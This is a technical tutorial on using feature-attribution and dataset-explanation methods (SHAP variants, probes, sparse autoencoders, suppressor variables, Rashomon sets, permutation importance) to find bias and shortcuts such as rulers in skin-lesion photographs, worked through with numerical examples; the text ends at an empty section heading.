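# Using explanation methods to find bias in training data and the inputs that drive a model's decisions

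## What it means to explain a dataset and to explain a model

A machine-learning model learns from examples. To build a skin-cancer classifier, engineers collect photographs that doctors have labelled malignant or benign, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. Explanation methods can describe either the data or the trained model. A data explanation describes patterns in the photographs and labels, such as which attributes go with which label, without describing any particular trained model. A model explanation describes what a trained model's outputs or internal workings depend on. People use both to look for bias, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same attribute.

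Suppose the dataset holds 1,000 skin photographs, 500 of malignant lesions and 500 of benign ones. Doctors sometimes lay a small ruler beside a lesion to record its size, and a ruler appears in 400 of the malignant photographs and 100 of the benign ones. A rule could ignore the skin and output "malignant" if there is a ruler and "benign" if there isn't. It would correctly classify the 400 malignant photographs with a ruler and the 400 benign ones without, so its accuracy would be 80%.

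One can also state the association in bits, information theory's unit of uncertainty. With equal numbers of each label, the label of a random photograph is as uncertain as a coin toss, which is one bit. If the photograph has a ruler, the odds become 80:20 in favour of malignant, and if it has none, they become 80:20 in favour of benign. Either way, about 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain, so knowing whether there is a ruler removes about 0.28 bits. Statisticians call this quantity mutual information. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for screening medical image datasets, calls it the attribute's *utility*. The ruler example is simplified, but the paper cites earlier work in which neural networks had picked up rulers as cues for melanoma.

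Suppose two teams each train a model on these photographs. The first model responds only to the ruler. The second responds to the shape and colour of the lesion, and is also right 80% of the time, both with and without a ruler. The two paragraphs above describe the photographs, so they hold for both models. But if someone crops the rulers out of all 1,000 images, the first model outputs "benign" every time and its accuracy drops to 50%, while the second model's accuracy stays at 80%.

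An ordinary accuracy test would miss this. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, point out that engineers usually take their test images from the same collection as the training images, so the test set contains the same association and relying on the ruler still improves accuracy. Comparing outputs for photographs with and without rulers doesn't reveal whether a model uses the ruler either. The second model outputs "malignant" for 340 of the 500 photographs with a ruler and 160 of the 500 without one, even though it never responds to rulers. The gap arises because more of the lesions beside rulers are malignant.

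Whether the association is *spurious* depends on where people will use the model. If the clinic that buys it photographs every lesion without a ruler, the association is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the dataset but not in the setting of use. The first model's reliance on it is a *shortcut*. If the clinic's doctors keep placing a ruler beside lesions that worry them, the association may well survive, but the first model's predictions would only repeat what the doctors already suspected. Delzer and Bender describe a general tendency of neural networks to rely on whichever predictive cue is simplest to fit, which gives some reason to expect the ruler model over the lesion model. However, a team cannot tell from the counts alone which of the two it has built.

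### Four questions about one attribute

The example separates four questions that people often run together under the word "bias":

1. Does the attribute go with the label?
2. Does the raw input reveal the attribute?
3. Does the trained model rely on the attribute?
4. Does the trained model represent the attribute, that is, carry information about it in its internal numbers?

We can tell by counting whether the ruler is associated with the label. Whether the photographs show the ruler is a separate fact about the data. For example, a hospital might note in its records that the doctor used a ruler, then crop every image close to the lesion. The note would still carry 0.28 bits of information about the diagnosis, but a model that receives only the images could not detect the ruler.

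Pavlak and colleagues call this second property *detectability* and measure it by training a separate network to predict the attribute from the images. The network can score well even when the attribute is not visible. They showed this by leaving the images unchanged and attaching made-up tags that correlated with the diagnosis to varying degrees. Where the correlation was reasonably strong, networks predicted the tag well above chance, because they could recognise signs of the disease and guess the tag from those. When the team counted only the information about the tag that remained after accounting for the diagnosis, every estimate was consistent with zero. Similarly, in the cropped ruler dataset, a network that diagnosed every lesion correctly would also predict the ruler attribute correctly in 80% of cases, even though no ruler is visible.

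How easily a model can detect a group from its inputs affects whether it learns a fault in the data. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, measured how well classifiers could identify patients' groups from medical images, on a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score for sex was 0.642 on photographs of the retina and 0.986 on one set of chest X-rays. For each of eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, they then relabelled 25% of the diseased people in one group as healthy, trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested all of them on clean data. They found no statistically significant loss of accuracy where the group score was below 0.9. Above 0.9, the loss for the mislabelled group grew as the score rose.

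Their explanation is that a model which cannot tell the groups apart has to apply one rule to everybody, so the correct labels of the unharmed group outweigh the wrong ones. This only works when a small share of the labels are wrong, as was the case here. The comparison also covers different diseases and image types, so readability was not the only thing that varied. Still, an auditor who looked only at the labels would have reported the same fault in all eleven cases.

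Reliance is a property of a particular trained model, and we test for it by changing the model's input and observing the output. Cropping out the rulers is one such test, and it works best when it leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged.

The last question, what a model represents, is the one most easily confused with what it relies on. A neural network turns its input into successive layers of numbers, called activations, before it produces an output. To check what these contain, researchers train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict some attribute from the activations. A probe might well detect rulers from the lesion model's activations. The model needs to detect edges to trace a lesion's border, and the same early activations would respond to a ruler's straight sides and tick marks, even if no later step used that information. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding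 AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, that activations can hold leftover information that later computation never uses.

Language models sometimes encode the correct answer without using it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) examined models that miscount the letters in a word. Probes recovered the correct count with over 80% accuracy in most layers, whether or not the model answered correctly. Accuracy fell at the position from which the model produces its answer, so some of the information seems to be lost before the model answers. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer identified the right answer with 0.739 accuracy on trials where the model had output a wrong one.

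Researchers can test whether a model uses information it represents by deleting that information. In *amnesic probing*, they find the direction in the activations that a probe uses to detect a property, subtract it, and measure whether the model's behaviour changes. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), the paper that introduced the method concluded that a probe's accuracy does not track how much the property matters to the task. Barez and colleagues note that deletion can remove too little or damage neighbouring information. They also note that unchanged behaviour does not prove the information is unused, since the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

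### Where dataset bias comes from

A dataset is biased when the way people collected, selected or labelled the data systematically misrepresents what the model is meant to learn or the people it will affect. Jones and Glocker distinguish dataset bias from ordinary model error by noting that it would show up even in a model that made no mistakes on its own biased data.

Bias can enter a dataset through who was in the sample. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the example of ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images. About 45% of its images came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on ImageNet did worse on categories such as "bridegroom" when the pictures came from Pakistan or India.

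Bias can enter through how people recorded the data, as in the ruler example. Jones and Glocker describe another case, in which clinics refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease, so the same condition looks more advanced in scans from one clinic than in scans from another.

Bias can also enter through the labels, which often stand in for something nobody measured directly. Police data record arrests, so people may take a model that predicts arrests to predict crime, even though some neighbourhoods are policed much more heavily than others. Jones and Glocker give a newer example, in which hospitals that use a language model to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports may get worse labels for reports in some languages.

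The right fix for a biased model depends on where the bias comes from. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles too often. She collects more photographs of women, and the problem shrinks. Her colleague has a model that underrates women who apply for jobs. He also collects more data on women, but it doesn't help, because his labels are ratings by human assessors, and the new ratings come from the same kind of assessor and carry the same bias.

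Gaps in the sample and quirks of recording are technical faults, not social harms in themselves. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) observe that such statistical biases can arise without prejudice or any intent to discriminate. A ruler beside a lesion harms nobody by itself, but it leads to harm if a model that relies on rulers is used in a clinic without them and misses patients' melanomas. Problems with labels can be technical faults or social harms. Poor label extraction in one language is a technical fault until someone's care depends on it, whereas ratings that are unfairly low for women record an injustice that has already happened, and a model that fits them will repeat it on new applicants.

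Data can also be biased without any technical fault. In 2018 women were 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, so an image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have matched that figure. Suresh and Guttag call this *historical bias*, where the data accurately reflect a state of the world that is itself objectionable. They borrow a distinction between *allocative* harms, which withhold opportunities or resources from a group, and *representational* harms, which demean a group or reinforce a stereotype about it. The search results could cause representational harm without causing allocative harm.

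A table of counts can't explain a dataset on its own. If a set of chest X-rays contains more diseased men than diseased women, the cause might be physiology or a history of unequal healthcare. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) leaves it to someone who knows the field to determine the cause before anyone corrects the imbalance. Jones and Glocker argue more generally that opposing causal accounts can always fit the same data, so every measure of bias depends on assumptions from outside the dataset, some of them ethical.

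### The tools and what each one describes

An explanation of a dataset can be as simple as the ruler count. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sorts explanations of a model by what they point to: parts of the input, concepts inside the model, or examples in the training data.

*Feature attribution* describes the model. It scores each input, such as a pixel, a word or a column in a table, for its part in one of the model's outputs. SHAP, the most common software family, takes the difference between the model's average output and its output for one case, and divides that difference among the inputs using a formula from game theory. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly.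 On the ruler model, a sound attribution method would give the ruler a high score. Barez and colleagues report that some methods were insensitive to the model's learned numbers, so the pictures they produce can hardly explain that model. *Counterfactual explanations*, which are related to these methods, look for the smallest change to an input that would flip the output, and they also describe the model.

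Analysts nevertheless often mistake attributions for findings about the data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reviewed business research and found this mistake widespread. An attribution explains only one of many models that could fit the same data. The two skin models' attributions, for example, would suggest different conclusions about the same 1,000 photographs.

*Concept methods* search a model's activations for a direction that matches a concept. The investigator supplies examples, such as photographs with and without rulers. Probes and concept activation vectors are both concept methods, and the latter can also estimate how sensitive the model's output is to the concept. These methods again explain the model, and the investigator has to think of the concept before testing for it.

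A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) removes that last requirement. It is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a dictionary of thousands. A person can name many of these features by looking at the inputs that activate them. Most researchers use SAEs to study the model that produced the activations. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead passes a collection of texts through a fixed "reader" model and uses the active features as labels for the texts. The reader can be unrelated to the model that wrote the texts and to any model that will be trained on them. An SAE can therefore help explain either a model or a dataset, and anyone who cites an SAE result has to say which. When an SAE is used to explain a model, an active "ruler" feature shows that the model represents rulers, but showing that the model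 relies on that feature requires a further test, such as switching it off.

*Training-data attribution* explains one output of a model by estimating which training examples most affected it. If the photographs with the most influence on a "malignant" output all contained rulers but showed quite different lesions, there would be good reason to suspect that the ruler had influenced the output. Barez and colleagues also include a simpler technique that searches the training text for passages identical to the model's output. Because this search does not use the model's internal numbers, a match shows that the passage was in the training data but not whether the output depended on it.

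## What the mathematics of feature importance says about data and models

A model's attribution scores may or may not contain information about the data, depending on how the method calculates them. With two inputs, the calculations are short enough to do by hand.

### The Shapley value

The formula behind SHAP dates from 1953, when Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's earnings among its players. Suppose the players join the team one at a time. A player's contribution is how much the earnings rise when that player joins, which usually depends on who has already joined. The Shapley value is the player's average contribution over all possible orders of joining. In SHAP, the players are a model's inputs and the earnings are the model's output for one case.

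For a model with n inputs, let v(S) be the output when only the inputs in the set S are known. The Shapley value of input j is

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j, and |S| is its size. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j.

The formula doesn't specify how to calculate v(S). The model needs a value for every input, so the analyst must choose a replacement for each hidden one. *Interventional* attribution draws the hidden inputs at random from the whole dataset, regardless of the known inputs, and averages the resulting outputs. *Conditional* attribution draws them only from cases that match the known inputs, so the replacement values follow the data's correlations. Interventional attribution is the most common, according to *We Need Explanation Cards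 to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026). Some papers call interventional attribution "marginal" or "off-manifold" and conditional attribution "observational" or "on-manifold".

Suppose two inputs, x1 and x2, each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The model is f = x1, so it returns the first input and ignores the second. We want to explain its output for a case where both inputs equal 1. The values of v are:

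| Known inputs | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Interventional and conditional attribution differ only in the row where x2 alone is known. Interventional attribution fills in x1 from the whole dataset, where x1 averages 0, while conditional attribution fills it in from cases with x2 = 1, where x1 averages 0.8.

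Two inputs can be revealed in two orders. Under interventional attribution, revealing x1 adds 1 in either order and revealing x2 adds nothing, so the scores are (1, 0). Under conditional attribution, revealing x1 adds 1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, for an average of 0.6. Revealing x2 adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, for an average of 0.4. The scores are (0.6, 0.4), so x2 gets 40% of the credit although the model doesn't use it.

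### Which version is right?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, regard that 40% as an error. In their example, two binary inputs are always equal and the model uses only one of them, but conditional attribution gives the unused input half of the credit. A non-zero conditional score therefore doesn't imply that the model depends on the input.

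Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional version by distinguishing a feature of a person in the world, such as income, from the number that someone enters into the program. Income may have many causes and effects in the world, but inside the program only the entered numbers cause the output. To find out what one number contributed, we should set it by hand. Doing so doesn't change the other numbers, so the hidden inputs should come from their ordinary distribution. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, had proposed the conditional version and used the interventional one as an approximation because it is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is the right quantity, and that trying to bring it closer to the conditional version is a mistake.

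Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that interventional attribution runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur. For example, if the inputs include age and years of work experience, it will create 20-year-olds with 30 years of experience. The training data contain no such people and so don't constrain the model's outputs for them, but the attribution scores still average over those outputs.

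Frye and colleagues also show that interventional attribution can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive attribute. If the other inputs determine a person's sex, a developer can replace any model that reads the "sex" field with one that infers sex from those inputs instead. The two models give the same outputs on real people, but the interventional score for sex drops to zero. Frye and colleagues tested this on US census data. They trained a network to predict whether someone earned over $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the sex input. The new model made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data. Its interventional score for sex was zero, but the two models had similar conditional scores.

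They also prove that if a model has learned the true probability of each label, its conditional v(S) equals the probability of the label given the inputs in S. This quantity is a property of the data, so it would be the same for any other model that had learned the true probabilities. They checked this with a model that predicted whether people had taken LSD based on their use of ten drugs. They retrained it on all 1,024 combinations of the ten inputs, and the average gain in accuracy from adding each input agreed with the original model's conditional scores. For a very good model, then, a conditional attribution is close to an explanation of the data. It reveals little about how that particular model works, since it would be the same for any equally good one.

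Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice of feature importance method depends on the purpose of the explanation. A person refused a loan wants to know what would change the bank's decision, so the explanation should be "true to the model". A biologist studying which genes affect a drug response is not particularly interested in the model itself, so the explanation should be "true to the data".

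Two experiments compared interventional and conditional rankings. In the first, each applicant's inputs to a model of loan default were ranked by score, and up to ten were set to their average values, starting from the top. Interventional rankings reduced the predicted risk much faster. The second experiment used real measurements of 1,000 genes and a drug response simulated from 40 of them. Conditional rankings found more of the 40. The gene model used Lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and conditional attribution gives some of the credit back to the dropped genes.

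These results mostly follow from the definitions. In a linear model, an input's interventional score is its weight times its distance from the average, which is how much the output changes when someone sets that input to the average. The result of the loan test was therefore almost certain in advance. Still, the two tests show that a method can do well at one task and badly at the other.

### A protected attribute and its proxy

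Suppose x2 is an applicant's ethnicity, coded as a number, and x1 is a score that a lender calculates from the applicant's postcode. Their correlation of 0.8 makes x1 a proxy for ethnicity. The lender's model is again f = x1.

Interventional attribution gives ethnicity a score of zero because editing the ethnicity field would change nobody's result. But the average output is 0.8 for applicants with x2 = 1 and −0.8 for applicants with x2 = −1, and an auditor who looked only at interventional scores would miss this difference. The conditional score of 0.4 reflects it, but an auditor unfamiliar with conditional attribution might wrongly report that the model uses the ethnicity field.

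Conditional attribution also gets worse at distinguishing the attribute from its proxy as their correlation rises. In the worked case, a model that uses only x1 gets scores of (0.6, 0.4) and a model that uses only x2 gets (0.4, 0.6). With a correlation of 1, both get (0.5, 0.5). Frye and colleagues can reply that two models with the same outputs on all the data have the same bias, but this is true only while the correlation holds. If many people move house, the postcode model and the ethnicity model will start to give different results. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) reports this in systems that choose a series of actions. They behaved identically in their original environment, although their attributions differed, but behaved differently once the environment changed.

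Conditional attribution can score an attribute the model never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then added body mass index (BMI), which was not an input, to the explanation. Interventional attribution gave BMI a score of zero. Conditional attribution gave it a nonzero score and reduced the scores of the model's inputs, so the scores depend on which attributes the analyst lists. Chen and colleagues suggest using this to detect dependence on an excluded sensitive attribute, but acknowledge that an analysis of correlations could do the same. In the lending example, comparing average outputs between groups is enough to find the problem.

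### Inputs that help without predicting anything

Some inputs improve a model's predictions even though they carry no information about the label on their own. Statisticians call them *suppressor variables*. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model can predict the disease better by adjusting the reading for the patient's age.

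In the simplest version, the signal s and the disturbance d are independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is y = s, and the model receives two inputs, x1 = s + d and x2 = d. The best prediction from x1 alone is x1/2, which leaves half of the label's variance unexplained. The model f = x1 − x2 removes the disturbance and predicts the label perfectly.

An audit that checks attributes one at a time would miss x2, even though the best model gives it as large a weight as x1. The correlation between x2 and the label is zero, and so is x2's utility score from the previous section, because knowing d reveals nothing about s.

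When s = 1 and d = 2, x1 = 3, x2 = 2 and the output is 1. Under interventional attribution, the model's average output is 3 when only x1 is known and −2 when only x2 is known. Revealing x1 adds 3 and revealing x2 subtracts 2, whichever is revealed first, so the scores are (3, −2).

Under conditional attribution, knowing that x1 = 3 gives an average output of 1.5, since on average s and d account for equal parts of the total. Knowing only x2 gives an average of 0. Revealing x1 adds 1.5 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. Revealing x2 adds nothing if it comes first and subtracts 0.5 if it comes second. Averaging over the two orders gives scores of 1.25 for x1 and −0.25 for x2, so conditional attribution shrinks the suppressor's score but doesn't reduce it to zero.

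*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derived the scores for a slightly more general problem with two inputs. Gradients, LIME, both versions of SHAP, permutation importance and counterfactual explanations all gave importance to the suppressor. Its weight in the best model can be more than twice that of the informative input, so ignoring inputs with low scores won't reliably exclude it. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already found the same tendency in simulations.

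From such cases, Haufe and colleagues conclude that most popular attribution methods can't reliably be used to check a model against expert knowledge, look for new scientific hypotheses or decide what to change in the world. They argue that all these uses rely on the *statistical association property*, which a method has if a non-zero score implies that the input is associated with the label. Most popular methods lack this property. Switching to a simple model doesn't help, because the problem arises even with a model as simple as x1 − x2.

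The same argument applies to protected attributes. Suppose a test score x1 is the sum of an applicant's skill s and an unfair advantage d that the test gives to the applicant's group, and x2 records d. The model x1 − x2 outputs skill alone, and its output is independent of the group. An auditor who sees a score of −2 for group membership might conclude that the model discriminates and remove x2. The best remaining model is x1/2, whose output does depend on the group and has a correlation of 0.71 with the group advantage.

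Suppressors are also easy to mistake for shortcuts. *Feature salience* (2026) discusses images with a watermark that carries no information about the label but helps the model remove unwanted variation. A method may highlight this watermark as it would a shortcut, so you can't distinguish the two from attributions alone. But losing a suppressor can affect a model differently from losing a shortcut. The ruler model from the previous section fails on photographs without rulers. In the suppressor example, if d is 0 for everyone, then x1 = s and x2 = 0, and the model is still right.

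An investigator has to remove the suppressor carefully. Setting x2 to 0 while leaving the disturbance in x1 changes the output to s + d and makes the predictions worse. Many researchers test attributions by deleting the highest-scoring inputs and checking whether performance drops. Haufe and colleagues point out that a method that highlights a suppressor would pass this test.

### Replies to the suppressor argument

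The argument of Janzing and colleagues suggests the reply that a non-zero score for x2 is right about the program, because editing only the x2 field changes the output of x1 − x2 by the same amount. If the disturbance itself changes in the world, x1 and x2 change together and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues make this second point themselves and question whether we should say that such a model "uses" x2 at all. The two sides agree on these facts but mean different things by an input's influence.

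Methods that avoid suppressors have the opposite fault, because they can give high scores to inputs the model doesn't use. Haufe's *pattern* method for linear models scores an input by its covariance with the model's output. It gives x2 a score of 0 in the suppressor case, but in the earlier case, where f = x1 and the correlation is 0.8, it gives the unused x2 a score of 0.8. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) demonstrates the problem on brain scans. The researchers trained a model to predict age from the scans of 2,600 people, with its weights fixed at zero outside a chosen region. The map produced by the pattern method didn't show that the model ignored the rest of the brain.

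Another problem with the statistical association property is that it would rule out some inputs that matter. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent fair coins, and the label is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match (the XOR rule). Neither coin on its own is associated with the label, so a method with the property would have to give both a score of zero, although together they determine the label. Martin and Haufe (2026) accept in *cc-Shapley* that, for this reason, scoring inputs one at a time is not enough.

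Martin and Haufe also show that suppressors cause problems when there is no particular model to explain. In their example, a patient may eat breakfast before a blood glucose test. The reading is 85 + 0.4 × grams of carbohydrates eaten + 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. If the reading is 125 and the patient ate 100 grams of carbohydrates, diabetes is very unlikely, because breakfast accounts for all 40 points above 85. If the patient ate nothing, the same reading makes diabetes almost certain.

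A large breakfast and diabetes both raise glucose, so once we know the glucose reading, evidence of a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely. Researchers call this *collider bias*. Carbohydrates therefore get a negative Shapley value, even when we calculate it from the data's own probabilities, and a reader could wrongly conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

The proposed solution, cc-Shapley, measures how informative carbohydrates would be if someone had set the patient's glucose directly, which cuts the link between glucose and its causes. Carbohydrates then get a score of zero. Interventional SHAP sounds similar, but it sets the numbers entered into a program and needs no knowledge of the world. To calculate cc-Shapley, an analyst has to know that breakfast and diabetes affect glucose and not the reverse, which the data alone generally can't establish.

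Another approach is to report more than one number per input. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) divides an input's contribution to predictive power into what it contributes alone, what comes from its interactions with other inputs, and what comes from its statistical dependence on them. In the suppressor case, adding x2 to x1 raises the explained share of the label's variance from 50% to 100%, and all of that gain comes from dependence. In the coin example, each coin's contribution comes entirely from interaction, a difference from the suppressor that a single score would hide.

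König and colleagues also show that no summary of predictive power can replace this division. They construct two datasets, one where the inputs are independent and their effects add up, and one where the inputs are correlated and interact. In both, each input alone explains half of the variance and the two together explain all of it, because in the second dataset the gain from interaction exactly offsets the loss from correlation. Their decomposition describes relationships in the data, so it can explain why a suppressor helps prediction but cannot show whether a particular model uses it.

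### Many models fit the same data

Models that rely on different inputs can predict equally well, as the ruler model and the lesion model do. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The *Rashomon set* contains every model of a given type whose error is close to that of the best one. In *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019), the analyst sets the limit as a percentage above the smallest error, such as 10%.

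Suppose x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.8 as before, and the label is their average plus random noise with a variance of 1. The best model is (x1 + x2)/2, and its mean squared error is 1. The models f = x1 and f = x2 each have an error of 1.1, so all three models are in the Rashomon set with a 10% tolerance. When both inputs equal 1, all three models output 1, but their interventional scores are (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

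A team that trained only the model f = x1 would get a score of zero for x2. That score is correct for the model, but the team would be wrong to conclude that x2 is unrelated to the label. Conditional attribution depends less on the choice of model. Its score for x2 ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 across the three models, instead of from 0 to 1, which is another reason to prefer it for questions about data.

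Such situations are common. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that noise in the world leads to many good models. *VAR* (2025), which presents a tool for exploring Rashomon sets, cites theoretical work showing that it is inevitable for a finite dataset to have several indistinguishably good models.

One can instead calculate an input's importance in every good model and report the range. Every good model needs the input if even the lowest value is high, and none needs it if even the highest value is low. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) argues that this range describes the problem and not just a single model. For small decision trees, *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) lists every good model, so one can read off the range.

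In the example, the ranges don't show that a model needs at least one of the two inputs. Each range starts at zero because a good model can leave out either input, but a model that leaves out both has an error of 1.9. The ranges also cover only one type of model. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) warns that the set of good models can change when one resamples the same dataset, and proposes estimating importance over many resampled datasets.

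Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that a ranking of inputs by importance cannot always meet three requirements at once: being faithful (it matches the model), stable (it stays the same after retraining) and complete (it ranks every pair of inputs). Suppose that one good model relies more on x1 and another relies more on x2. A complete ranking has to put one input above the other. If the ranking is the same for both models, it is unfaithful to one of them, and if it changes to match each model, it is not stable. They checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

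Retraining a model with a different random seed made feature importance rankings unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. When two inputs are interchangeable, each ranks above the other about half of the time. For example, a lender might tell rejected applicants the main reason for its decision. Income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, so the main reason can switch from one to the other about half of the time when the lender retrains the model on the same data.

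Caraker and colleagues conclude that audits which use SHAP to look for proxy discrimination are unreliable when inputs are correlated. This is right for conclusions about the data or the lender's method of training models, but it doesn't undermine explanations of a model the lender is using. They stress that SHAP correctly calculates each model's Shapley values. The 50% figure also applies only to interchangeable inputs. If a protected attribute predicted the label much better than its proxy, their order of importance would change less often.

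The proposed remedy is to average the attributions of at least 25 models and report a tie between interchangeable inputs. In the example above, this would give x1 and x2 roughly equal scores. The average is stable, but it may not match the attributions of any single model, so a rejected applicant would still need an explanation of the model that made the decision. Conditional SHAP doesn't avoid the impossibility when the correlated inputs have equal causal effects.

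### Importance measures for a whole dataset

The scores so far explain one output at a time. *Global* importance measures give each input a single score for the whole dataset, usually based on how much the model's error grows without it. They differ in how they take the input away:

- **Permutation importance** shuffles the input's values across cases and keeps the model as it is.
- **Conditional permutation importance** replaces the values in a way that preserves their correlations with the other inputs.
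- **LOCO** (leave one covariate out) trains a new model without the input.
- **LOCI** (leave one covariate in) trains a model on that input alone and compares it with a constant prediction.
- **SAGE** applies the Shapley formula to the reduction in error. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) introduced it as a measure of predictive power. It has a marginal version and a conditional version, which fill in hidden inputs in the same two ways as SHAP.

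*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) explains what we can infer about the data from each measure of feature importance. It distinguishes whether an input is associated with the label by itself, whether it adds information once we know all the other inputs, and whether it does so once we know only a chosen set of them. We can answer at most one of these questions with a single score.

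The table gives their rules for a non-zero score. The last two columns show each measure's result for x2 in the two worked cases, using mean squared error. In the "unused input" case, the label is y = x1, the model is f = x1, and x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.8. In the "suppressor" case, the label is y = s and the model is f = x1 − x2.

| Measure | What a non-zero score shows | Assumption | Unused input | Suppressor |
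|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCI | The input alone is associated with the label | Best possible models | 0.64 | 0 |
| Permutation | The input alone is associated with the label | The input is independent of the others among cases with the same label | 0 | 2 |
| Conditional permutation | The input adds information to all the others | None about the model | 0 | 1 |
| LOCO | The input adds information to all the others | Best possible models | 0 | 0.5 |
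| Conditional SAGE | The input adds information to some set of the others, possibly an empty set | Best possible model | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Marginal SAGE | No general rule | – | 0 | 0 |

LOCI correctly shows that the unused input is associated with the label and that the suppressor is not. Conditional permutation importance and LOCO correctly show that the suppressor adds information about the label beyond what x1 provides, and that the unused input does not. Permutation importance gives a misleading result for the suppressor because x1 and x2 are positively correlated among cases with the same label, which violates the method's assumption.

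Marginal SAGE gives the suppressor, x2, a value of exactly zero, although the model relies on it. Revealing x2 first makes the predictions worse by the same amount as revealing it second makes them better, so the two contributions cancel out. Marginal SAGE is always zero for an input the model doesn't depend on, but the suppressor shows that a value of zero doesn't mean the model ignores the input.

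The names of the SAGE measures add to the confusion. In statistics, marginal association is an input's association with the label on its own. The function underlying conditional SAGE tests for marginal association, because for a single input it equals LOCI. Marginal SAGE has more to do with whether an input adds information to the others, but people have linked it to marginal association, as *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) points out.

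A score of zero is harder to interpret than a non-zero score. The model may have missed a real association, or using the association may not reduce the model's measured error. For example, an input might affect how widely the label varies but not its average. A model that minimises squared error only has to predict the average, so the best possible model can ignore that input. Ewald and colleagues show that for most of these measures, a zero implies no association if the model predicts the probability of every possible label as accurately as it can be predicted. The two SAGE versions and permutation importance also have different requirements for the correlations between inputs.

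Ewald and colleagues describe an analyst who trains a model on 731 days of bicycle rentals and gets different rankings from permutation importance and LOCO. The inputs that LOCO ranks highest, including season, temperature and day of the week, contain information about rentals that the other inputs don't. An input with high permutation importance might only be correlated with other inputs that matter.

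In one simulation, two inputs were nearly identical and unrelated to the label. A linear model trained on this data contained the term 0.36x1 − 0.36x2, which was close to zero before shuffling. Shuffling either input moved the term away from zero and increased the error, so permutation importance rated both inputs as relevant.

Shapley scores can also mislead when used to decide which inputs to keep. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites counterexamples showing that the Shapley value's mathematical properties don't guarantee a good selection. In the table, conditional SAGE gives the unused input a higher score than the suppressor, even though the unused input could be dropped without loss and dropping the suppressor would leave half of the label's variance unexplained.

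In practice, all rules that require the best possible model are approximations. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) proves that errors in LOCO and SAGE estimates depend on how far the trained models fall short of the best ones. For SAGE, these shortfalls add up over all possible subsets of inputs. According to the paper, exact sampling for conditional SAGE is intractable, and programs typically shuffle values instead. An analyst who wants the conditional version should therefore check what the software calculates. Ewald and colleagues note that one can test whether an attribute by itself is associated with the label directly from the data, without training a model.

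## Simulations that test whether model explanations describe the data

Most of the rules in the previous section hold for the best possible model, which nobody has. Researchers test how well an explanation of an ordinary model describes the data by writing a formula, generating a dataset from it, training a model on the dataset and comparing the explanation with the formula. They can't do this with real data because they don't know the true relationships.

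### How business researchers read SHAP scores

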